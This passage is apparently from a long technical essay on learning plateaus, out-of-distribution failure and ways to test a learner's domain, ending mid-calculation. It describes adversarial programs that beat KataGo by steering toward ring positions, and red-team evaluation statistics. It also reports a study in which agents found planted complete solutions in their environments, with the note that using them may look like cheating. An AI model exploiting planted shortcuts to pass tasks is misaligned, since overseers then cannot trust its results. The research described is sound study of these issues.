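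Changing the reward can prevent the losses. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) gave rollouts a bonus if the model's internal representation of them differed from those of other rollouts for the same problem. When allowed many attempts per problem, models did worse after standard training than before it, but not after training with the bonus. On one mathematics competition, a model trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model with standard training did in 256.

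In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 12 and 14 billion weights on 48,000 mathematics problems. In mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1,024 fell. But on BoxNet, a task the larger model rarely solved at first, its pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. On a programming benchmark, adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024. Cheng, Xie and colleagues' rollout experiments are consistent with these results, since extra rollouts mostly made models more reliable on easy problems and able to solve more of the hard ones.

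Cheng, Huang and colleagues also compared how the larger model solved 240 questions before and after training, with 16 answers per question each time. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the original model's 16 answers. This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it seems, because a method that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

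Even a large rise in pass@1,024 can come from an ability the model already had. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, pass@1,024 for that problem rises from 1% to nearly 100%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that choosing existing strategies more or less often is enough to widen or narrow the range of problems solved. Since a language model has some chance of producing almost any text, no sharp line separates a new ability from an extremely rare one. For someone with a stalled model, whether the ability is new matters less than whether training has made the solution common enough to find.

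### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study whether such plateaus are predictable. They fitted this curve to the share of correct answers, *R*, after an amount of computing *C*:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*₀ is the starting score, *A* the ceiling, *C*(mid) the computing needed for half the possible gain, and *B* the steepness of the curve. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU hours closely predicted the scores over the next 50,000. This is good evidence that diminishing returns can follow a regular course for a given model, set of problems and training recipe.

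The ceiling differed between recipes, partly because of numerical error. The program that generates rollouts and the program that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of the final recipe varied by about 0.02, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Allowing longer answers, using larger batches and starting with a larger model also raised the ceiling. Many other popular changes mainly affected how quickly the model approached it.

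When Khatri and colleagues combined the best settings and then undid them one at a time, the performance ceiling barely changed. Even undoing the increase in numerical precision made little difference for the smaller model. All these variants used the same model and problems, so the remaining limit may well come from one or both of those. But changing settings one at a time can miss a cause if another setting compensates for it.

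The formula also has a ceiling built in, so a good fit can't establish that one exists, just as a fitted power law can't establish a noise floor. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the formula with a curve that has no ceiling and rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing. Over the first 200 steps of two training runs, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. When the researchers continued both runs to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the curve without a ceiling, while the one also trained on programming began to level off.

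## How well do trained systems perform just outside their experience?

A system's score on familiar problems doesn't show how well it will do on slightly different ones, whether or not the score has levelled off. In Go, street navigation and planetary motion, researchers tested systems that were close to perfect inside their training domain and found serious failures just outside it.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

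Go is a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture enemy groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, learned by self-play, playing against itself and training on the results. The rules of Go are complete, so KataGo could reach any possible position in self-play. In theory, idealized forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

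Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first attacker exploited a technicality about when a game ends, so they patched KataGo against that trick and trained another. This second attacker used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It still won 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move.

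The attacker loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by steering the game towards positions in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe. Human experts learned the method and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

Self-play can leave such a gap because both players have the same gap. A program that overestimates the safety of rings has little reason to attack one, so its games rarely produce the evidence that would correct the estimate. The learner that abandoned the better of two options was stuck for the same reason.

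KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In the last column of the table, the defended program searched about 65,000 positions per move.

| Defence | Games lost to attackers already known | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
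|---|---|---|
| Self-play from ring positions | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | A few per cent | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attackers all used rings again, with differences in size and shape that human players find unimportant. The defended programs had learned to handle the examples in their training without learning the general idea. The third defence also ruled out one suspected cause, the convolutional networks that most Go programs use. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, though they can't rule out a general weakness of deep learning.

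The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained less than 5% as much as the program from the second row, beat that program 81% of the time at a modest search depth, but only 4% of the time when the program searched eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger variety of attacks, or training against a population of different opponents, might eventually close the gap. Their last test was on a version of KataGo from May 2024.

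### Taxi routes with detours

KataGo lost to an opponent trained to find its weakness, but a system can also fail simply because its circumstances become unusual. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. Almost every next move the networks predicted was legal, and 97% of the routes from the network trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

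The researchers then forced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal move it had ranked lowest. The table gives the share of trips that still followed real streets to the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each move | Shortest routes | Altered shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 66% | 64% | 100% |
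| 10% | 6% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 93% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 51% |

The shortest routes average about 38 moves, so a 1% chance of a detour at each move means that roughly a third of trips include one. About the same share of trips failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to ruin a trip. The second network had ten times as many training routes as the first and did no better. The third had three times as many as the second, but its main advantage was probably that random walks reach places where a sensible driver would not go.

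Predicting legal moves is weak evidence that a network has learned the map. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, ignoring the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A better test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network that has learned the map should accept the same continuations after both. The random-walk network passed this test about half the time, and the others at most 10% of the time.

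Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the networks had recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas show in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that this was wrong for the random-walk network. They could identify the current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and they could usually tell where each street led. The network had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position, especially late in a trip when the destination was still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of its training but 5.4% of a test with more distant destinations. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal for the correct position, the network's success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%.

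The networks trained on shortest routes did lack a good map. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections in them to the same standard. Both kinds of network drove through buildings, but for different reasons, so they need different remedies. More random walks would include some of the situations in which the third network gets lost, whereas more shortest routes would still leave out most wrong turns.

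### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions using a rule that works only for the cases in its training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where planets would go next. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

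Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

To test whether the network had learned anything like this law, the researchers trained it further on examples of the true force and then searched for a formula that matched its answers. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

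The test may explain part of this failure. Almost nothing about a light planet's mass can be inferred from its orbit, so the network could hardly have calculated a force that depends on it. But the distance to the sun was available, and the formulas got its effect on the force wrong too.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how the network received its data. The original project had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given every interval an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which intervals were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. This improved the predictions, but a network that could use the last 100 positions still learned to fit ellipses. Its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly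 and the force only roughly. With only the last two positions, the result reversed, and the network encoded the force almost perfectly.

The network that fitted ellipses made more accurate predictions, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked it over the force-based network. The training domain gives no evidence against that choice, because a single planet circling a sun does follow an ellipse. But when a spacecraft fires its engine, it leaves its old ellipse, and a system that can only fit ellipses cannot work out the new path. A system that calculates forces can add the engine's thrust. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better with unfamiliar cases.

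### How current models handle unfamiliar games

The networks in these experiments were specialized, and most were small. The leading general-purpose models are now much better at working out an unfamiliar task. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test of this ability in which a model plays small interactive games without being told the rules or the goal. The model has to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then plan.

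The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 therefore scores 1%, even though it solves the level.

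| 2026 | Model | Score | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Official |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Official, with notes carried forward |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Special adapter |

The September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December one from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Under the scoring rule announced in March, 100% means the model needed no more actions than the human baseline on any level.

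Some of the early weakness came from the test setup. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's setup kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of cutting it off. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepted such settings as fair because they were not designed for these games and any customer can use them. A low score on an unfamiliar task can therefore reflect the test setup as well as the model's limits.

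A high score on such a test also becomes harder to interpret once developers know its format. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one known game using software written for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar game using the same software. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move. But it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. These July results may not hold for newer models, but they suggest that some of the rapid progress came from including this type of game in the training domain, alongside a real improvement in reasoning.

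### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a system could detect an input outside its experience, it could request help instead of guessing. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold.

Two common types of detector use a classifier trained only on familiar classes. One raises an alarm when the classifier's highest probability for any label is low. The other uses the classifier's features, the numbers it calculates from an input just before choosing a label. If *e*(*x*) is the list of features for input *x*, *μ*_c the average for class *c*, and Σ a matrix describing how features vary within classes, the detector calculates

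$$d(x)=\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

With a single feature, this is the square of how many standard deviations the input is from the nearest class average. A large value triggers the alarm.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither confidence-based nor distance-based detectors measure what engineers want to know, which is whether an input comes from a new source. Low confidence means that no familiar label clearly fits best, and a large distance means that the input's features are unusual. An input from a new source may cause neither. For example, they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The training hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network represented most dogs much like cats. Given one dog and one familiar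 picture, the distance-based detector ranked the dog as more unusual only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

The confidence-based detectors did poorly on larger classifiers too. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, they missed more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Suppose a detector for the company's spam filter performed like this, and 50 of every 1,000 messages were in Portuguese. It would flag fewer than 20 Portuguese messages and about 48 of the 950 English ones, so most of its alarms would be false.

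The usual remedies have limits. Disagreement within an ensemble becomes less useful as familiar data accumulate, because its members' predictions become more confident. Li and colleagues also tried adding an "other" class, represented by cups and skyscrapers, to a classifier for keyboards and porcupines. The classifier then labeled bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice. Larger models have richer features and do better. But even with the largest model they tested, a separate classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images had an error rate above 5%, because some familiar and unfamiliar images had indistinguishable features.

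Some reported failures have a simpler explanation. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a benchmark that mistakenly counted one training class as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised the detector's ranking score from 0.326 to 0.911, where 0.5 is chance. The paper presents its finding as complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, and it too finds a gap between ordinary detectors and those with access to unfamiliar examples. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, note that detection works reasonably well in practice. An alarm can therefore be useful, but the lack of one is poor evidence that an input is familiar.

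### What theory allows

A perfect model of familiar data would not solve the problem. Let *π* be the share of inputs that come from a new source. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input *x* is one of them is

$$P(\text{new}\mid x)=\frac{\pi\,p(x\mid \text{new})}{\pi\,p(x\mid \text{new})+(1-\pi)\,p(x\mid \text{familiar})}$$

Suppose 5% of the company's mail comes from a new source, and 1% of familiar messages contain only a link. If half of the new messages also contain only a link, a link-only message has a 72% chance of being new. If only one new message in 10,000 does, the chance is 0.05%. The familiar mail is identical in both cases, so the engineers could not use it to work out which figure is right, however much of it they had.

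Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proves several impossibility theorems for this problem. The theorems use a standard criterion, which requires a learner with enough data to come close to the best achievable performance with high probability. Fang also shows that the conditions behind these theorems don't always hold in practice, and gives other conditions under which a detector can be learned. Those other conditions have to restrict what the engineers might meet, much as the number-guessing game became solvable with certainty once the learner knew the size of the hidden set.

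Garov and Chaudhuri show that several problems that are unlearnable under the strict criterion become learnable under a weaker one. The strict criterion requires one amount of data that is enough in every case, while theirs lets the amount depend on the case. But engineers who don't know which case they face may not know when their detector has had enough data, so learnability in this sense doesn't guarantee that they can rely on the detector at any given time.

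### Familiar inputs under a different rule

Portuguese mail at least contains different words from English mail, which gives a detector something to measure. Now suppose that most customers want a certain shop's weekly offers, until the shop changes owners and they start to regard the same messages as spam. The wording and the number of messages stay the same. Write *x* for a message and *y* for its correct label. The probability of the two together is

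$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)$$

The change affects only the second factor, the rule that connects messages to labels. A detector that uses only the messages depends only on the first factor, so its scores have exactly the same distribution before and after the change. It can do no better than chance at detecting the change, however good its features are. In the opposite case, when a strange input follows the old rule, the worst result is an unnecessary alarm.

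Only the labels can reveal such a change, and they may arrive slowly. If the shop's offers make up one message in 1,000, and customers correct one mistake in 50, the first correction arrives after about 50,000 messages on average.

The Go and taxi failures were less extreme, since the inputs did differ from those in training, though only by combining ordinary parts in a rare way. Beckmann and colleagues found that a single forced move disturbed the random-walk network's internal state no more than a free one did. The network failed because many forced moves left the taxi far from its destination late in the trip. In Go, Tseng and colleagues concluded that the programs did not represent ring shapes as a feature. A detector that used KataGo's own features might therefore miss a dangerous ring that an amateur could easily see.

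## How can a learner test whether its domain is larger than it supposed?

Alarms can miss unfamiliar cases, so engineers also have to look for them. The email company can search its existing results for signs that the filter doesn't fit them, change the filter, or change where the mail comes from. These tests help check different explanations for the 2% plateau, which may be due to noise, rare cases, a limit in the filter, or kinds of mail missing from the data.

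### Rejecting a whole hypothesis class

When the truth lies outside a learning program's hypothesis class, the program usually keeps searching or settles on a wrong hypothesis. Mukouchi and Arikawa (1993), in *Inductive Inference Machines That Can Refute Hypothesis Spaces*, asked when a program could discover that all its hypotheses are wrong. Their program guesses as data arrive, like the learner in the number game, but it can also reject its whole class and stop. It must eventually either settle on the truth, if the class contains it, or reject the class, if not.

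In the number game, a learner can test whether its domain is larger than it supposed if it assumes that the hidden set has at most three members, because a fourth number contradicts every such set. A learner that assumes exactly three members would also be contradicted by a fourth number, but if the hidden set is {3, 8}, it will wait forever for a third. A learner that allows any finite set can never discover that the hidden set is infinite, because the numbers it has heard so far always form a finite set.

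Mukouchi and Arikawa proved that a program that is given only members of a set can test whether its domain is larger than it supposed exactly when its class of candidate sets meets three conditions. The class must contain every nonempty subset of each of its sets, and it must not contain an endless chain of larger and larger sets. A computer must also be able to work out whether some set in the class contains every item on a given list. Few useful classes qualify, because these conditions exclude any class that contains an infinite set.

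A program can test much larger classes if it is also told which items don't belong. Suppose the company assumes that all scams follow one pattern, such as "Dear X, you have won Y", where X and Y can be any text. A 60-character scam fits only patterns of at most 60 characters, so there are finitely many to check. The program can try them in turn, drop each one that misclassifies a message, and reject the class when none are left. The same method works for rules that combine up to a fixed number of patterns, such as ten. Without such a limit, a rule could include every scam on file as a separate pattern, so no finite amount of mail would contradict the class.

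A program can therefore discover that its class is too small only if the class is limited enough for data to contradict it. Data can't contradict a neural network large enough to memorize any set of labelled messages, just as it can't contradict the rule with unlimited patterns. The theory also assumes correct labels, and a single mislabelled message could make the program reject a class that contains the truth. With correct labels, a rejection shows that the filter is the problem and that more mail won't help. If the program hasn't rejected its class, the engineers learn little, because a rejection can take any length of time and the messages that would contradict the class may never arrive.

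### Looking for patterns in the errors

Real labels are noisy, so engineers need tests that allow for some errors and detect patterns in them. The filter is calibrated on newsletters if it gives each one a 20% probability of being spam and readers mark 20% of them as spam. But suppose a tenth of newsletters advertise gambling, and readers mark 92% of those and 12% of the rest. If the filter blocked the gambling newsletters, its overall error rate would fall from 2% to about 1.2%.

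Multicalibration is a stricter standard that can expose this. Write *f*(*x*) for the predicted probability, *y* for the outcome (1 if the reader marks the message and 0 if not), and *h*(*x*) for membership of a group, which is also 1 or 0. A predictor is multicalibrated if, for every group *h* in a chosen family and every range *I* of predictions,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,h(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\in I\}\,(y-f(x))\,\big]\Big| \le \alpha$$

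where *α* is the tolerance. Averaged over all newsletters, the gambling group gives 0.1 × (0.92 − 0.20) = 0.072, so the filter fails if the tolerance is 0.01. Unlike the test with pairs of readers, this one needs only a single label per message, but someone has to choose the groups.

At Meta, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025, *MCGrad*) automated the search for groups. Their program trains decision trees to correct a model's predictions, using chosen features of each case and the prediction itself. It repeats this on the corrected predictions until the loss on held-back data stops falling. If the first round doesn't reduce that loss, the program leaves the model unchanged.

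In live tests, this beat Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities with one simple formula, on 24 of 27 models. Among more than 120 other deployments, it lowered the log loss of 88.7% of models. Some of that improvement may have come from correcting ordinary miscalibration, but the comparison with Platt scaling suggests that many models had missed patterns in particular groups. For those models, noise can't have caused all of the remaining error.

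If the program finds nothing to correct, there may still be patterns that its trees or the chosen features can't capture. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, make this limit exact. They imagine a tester who receives cases with either their real outcomes *y* or invented outcomes *ỹ*, drawn at random using the predicted probabilities. The predictor passes if, for every test *A* in a chosen family,

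$$\big|\Pr[A(x,y)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

When the tester also sees the predicted probabilities, passing the tests is equivalent to multicalibration for a closely related family of groups. Dwork and colleagues also proved that a predictor that passes needs to grow only in proportion to the size of the tests and to 1/*ε*², however complicated the real process is.

A predictor can therefore pass these tests while missing nearly all the structure in the outcomes. For example, the output of a good pseudorandom generator is fully determined, but no feasible test can distinguish it from coin flips, so a predictor that always gives 50% passes. Like predictive checks, these tests also use only cases from the existing source, so they can't reveal what that source leaves out.

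### Changing the model

If the errors show no pattern, the engineers can change the filter and retrain it on the same mail, as researchers did with stalled language models. They might allow rules that use word order, start training from different weights, or train for longer, preferably making one change at a time. If the error rate on fresh mail falls, noise did not cause all of the old filter's errors. The engineers can check for rare cases by training the old filter on additional mail of the same kind.

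Comparing both filters on the same messages makes small improvements easier to detect. Suppose that among 10,000 fresh messages, the new filter corrects 15 of the old one's errors and makes 5 new ones, which lowers the error rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the filters were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the new one would occur about 2% of the time. With separate samples, each filter would need roughly 150,000 messages, as calculated earlier.

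If the plateau doesn't move, the errors may be noise, but the new class could also lack the right rule or need more data to find it. An October 2026 proposal by Fokoué (2026), in *sHAIL-Causal*, turns the enlargement of the class into a routine. It arranges hypothesis classes like a staircase, with each class containing the one below, and the learner is meant to move up when it has learned what it can from its present class. In the basic algorithm, the learner finds the best hypothesis *h*ₖ on each step and calculates how much it improves on the previous one:

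$$S_k=\hat R(h_{k-1})-\hat R(h_k)$$

*R̂* is the average loss on the data. If *S*ₖ is less than a chosen threshold, the learner stops and keeps the hypothesis from the step below.

But a step that doesn't help may come just before one that helps a lot. Suppose scammers imitate two banks, and a message is a scam exactly when the bank in the sender's name differs from the bank in the address. If all four combinations of name and address are equally common, neither clue helps alone, but together they identify every scam. A learner that added one clue at a time, and stopped when a clue didn't help, would never try both.

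Fokoué found a similar problem when simulating a version that searches for the causes of an outcome. This version also compares the model's errors across environments, such as different groups of customers, because a model based on the true causes should make similar errors everywhere. In one simulation, adding one of the true causes to a model with no variables made the errors differ slightly more between environments, which misled a search that added variables one at a time. With six candidate variables and 3,000 observations per environment, that search found the right causes in 50% of simulated datasets. Testing small groups of variables together, and accepting only additions that clearly helped, raised this to 100%.

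This is weak evidence for a general method. The simulations used small linear models and eight datasets per setting. A method that works 69% of the time would succeed on all eight about 5% of the time. Fokoué picked the threshold for this demonstration and reports that the improved search did not work consistently with 600 observations per environment. The guarantee for the causal version also requires environments in which every cause varies.

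### Probing outside the usual data

To find a gap in the source, engineers have to collect cases that the source leaves out. Suppose they collect probes, such as messages from countries where the company has no customers yet, and call a probe a surprise if it reveals a kind of failure they didn't know about. Let *p* be the probability that a probe brings a surprise. If the probes are independent, the chance that *n* of them bring none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

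$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3 \;\Rightarrow\; p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. This is called the rule of three. After 300 probes without a surprise, the engineers can be 95% confident that the surprise rate is below about 1%, in the sense that a rate of 1% or more would have produced at least one surprise at least 95% of the time.

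A learner would need about 300,000 probes without a surprise to put the rate of surprises below one in 100,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests of AI models for harmful behaviour. If a model gives no harmful responses to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, its harm rate on such prompts is probably below about 0.6%. That is good evidence against common harms, but current test sets are several orders of magnitude too small to provide similar evidence against rare, catastrophic ones.

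Someone also has to notice the surprises. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three for drug trials that report no side effects, but tells readers to consider how thoroughly each trial looked for them. Similarly, if nobody at the company reads Portuguese, 300 Portuguese probes may seem to contain no surprises.

The 1% limit applies only to cases drawn the same way as the probes. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, show that testers can correct for a different mix of cases if they know how common each kind is in the domain relative to the probes, and if this ratio has a finite maximum. Suppose the domain is 5% Portuguese mail and 95% English, but the probes are half of each. The ratio is 0.1 for Portuguese mail and 1.9 for English. The simplest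 correction multiplies the limit by the larger ratio, so 300 clean probes put the surprise rate in the whole domain below about 1.9%. If the probes include no Portuguese mail, its ratio is infinite and the correction gives no limit.

The rule of three also assumes that the engineers fix the number of probes in advance. If they continue until they get a long enough run without surprises, they may stop because of a lucky streak. Li and colleagues avoid this with an imaginary gambler who starts with one coin and bets that the surprise rate has fallen below some value *u*. After each probe, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

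$$1+\lambda(u-s)$$

where *s* is 1 for a surprise and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the size of the bet. While the true rate is still at least *u*, the bets don't favour the gambler, so the chance of reaching 20 coins during that time is at most 5%. With *u* = 1% and *λ* = 1, each clean probe multiplies the wealth by 1.01, and 302 clean probes in a row bring it above 20. The engineers can therefore check after every probe at almost no extra cost. But a surprise multiplies the wealth by 0.01, and recovering from it takes 463 clean probes. The full method averages over different bet sizes and starting times, which reduces the damage from early surprises.

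Li and colleagues tested the method on records of AI coding agents, in which they had identified 538 kinds of failure. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that the next one had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind. By the rule of three, 30 sessions would have been enough if none had revealed a new kind, but new kinds kept appearing. When an AI judge did most of the labelling, people had to check only 896 sessions, but the test needed 8,943 in total.

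If the engineers have new mail but no labels for it, they can sometimes find out whether the filter will work on it. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) defines a learner that receives labelled cases from the old source and unlabelled ones from the new source. The learner must produce a rule with a guaranteed limit on its error on the new cases, unless it detects a difference between the sources, in which case it may produce no rule. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) gives efficient algorithms for networks with one hidden layer. But the guarantee is useful only if one rule works well on both sources, and the engineers can't establish that from unlabelled mail.

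### Who chooses the probes

The 300 probes won't include Portuguese mail if nobody at the company has thought of it. Suppose the company's own tests have a 50% chance of missing a particular gap. A second round by the same people may miss it for the same reason, so the chance that both rounds miss it could still be 50%. If an outside tester also misses half of such gaps, but for unrelated reasons, the chance that both miss it would be 25%. For example, a separate program, not self-play, exposed KataGo's weakness with rings.

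A skilled tester can also replace many random probes. In an example from Kaur, a tester would produce a failure 90% of the time in an unsafe system and 10% of the time in a safe one. If the tester doesn't produce a failure, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a system's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the tester is equally likely to produce a failure in both kinds of system, the result is not evidence for either.

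Outside testers need to be able to choose the cases they try. Dwork and colleagues show, under plausible assumptions about computing, that it is much harder for a predictor to pass their tests when testers can query it on any case than when they see only its past predictions. They therefore argue that auditors should be able to query a risk-prediction program directly.

### Research on open-world AI

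Research on open-world AI tests whether systems can recognize for themselves that their domain has changed. Holder and colleagues describe SAIL-ON, a research programme that the US defence agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams designed the agents and six others evaluated them. A firewall between the two sides kept designers from preparing for particular changes, but this secrecy also made it harder for peer reviewers to verify the results.

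*NovPhy* (2023) tests whether agents can detect and adapt to changes in Angry Birds, a game in which players shoot birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It combines eight changes, such as inverted gravity or a sudden storm, with five types of physical problem. Each trial begins with ordinary levels and switches to changed ones at a random point. A detection counts as correct only if the agent reports a change after the switch and never before it, so an agent that always reports a change scores zero. People were better than the eleven agents tested at both detecting the changes and adapting to them.

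SAIL-ON also found that agents could perform well after a change without detecting it accurately, sometimes because their methods didn't depend on what had changed. In the final phase, agents also had to identify each change's type, but this didn't significantly help them adapt.

Agents built on language models can also miss the significance of what they find. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in agents' environments. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50% of cases. On AppWorld, they read in over 90% of attempts that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but used it in fewer than 7%.

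Some agents may have avoided the solutions because using them looked like cheating, so these figures may overstate the problem. But the settings that made agents most likely to use their discoveries also gave the best results on the original tasks, which suggests that the experiment measured a useful ability.

Two recent benchmarks change the environment. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) alters hidden rules without warning, so an agent must infer the change from its declining performance. Agents often reasoned well once they had informative evidence, but struggled to seek it out and to recognize when older evidence no longer applied. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) changes something that a successful strategy relied on while keeping the task solvable. Observing the change did not by itself determine whether agents recovered. Training on altered environments improved their results on altered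 tasks they had not trained on, so agents can learn at least part of this skill. Until they learn it reliably, engineers should check a probe's results for surprises themselves instead of relying on the agent to report them.

### The tests compared

The table includes two tests from the discussion of uncertainty, predictive checks and Young's falsification test.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
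|---|---|---|
| Rejecting the whole class | A class that is too small | Errors of a class that can fit any data; gaps in the source |
| Predictive check | Misfit of the kind it measures | Other misfit; gaps in the source |
| Multicalibration | Patterns in the groups it searches | Patterns outside those groups; gaps in the source |
| More of the same data | Rare cases | Very rare cases; limits of the learner; gaps in the source |
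| Richer class, better search or more computing | A limit of the old learner | Gains that need a further change; gaps in the source |
| Young's falsification test | That the source is informative | Information that arrives too slowly to measure |
| *n* random probes | Surprises more common than about 3/*n* | Rarer surprises; cases the probes leave out |
| Outside tester | Gaps the designers overlooked | Blind spots the tester shares with them |
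| Unannounced changes | Failure to notice or adapt | Weaknesses that only other changes would expose |

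## When is it right to stop learning?

Every test in the table can miss something, so engineers who wait for proof that nothing is left to learn will never stop testing. They can stop without believing that the domain is closed if the likely benefit of the next test doesn't justify the time and money it takes.

### The value of one more probe

The value of information is the amount by which a learner can expect an observation to improve its decision. Write *U*(*a*) for the worth of action *a* and *x* for the result of the observation. Then

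$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

The first term is the average worth of the best action chosen after seeing the result, and the second is the worth of the best action chosen without it. The difference is never negative for a learner that follows Bayes' rule, because the learner could always ignore the result. An observation that could not change any decision has no value.

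Suppose the email company thinks there is a 5% chance that its domain contains a region it has not recognized, such as a type of fraud that arrives by a route nobody has checked. Finding the region would be worth 1,000 dollars. Each probe costs 5 dollars and finds the region 20% of the time if it exists. The first probe is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000, or 10 dollars, which is twice its cost. After *n* failed probes, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the region to

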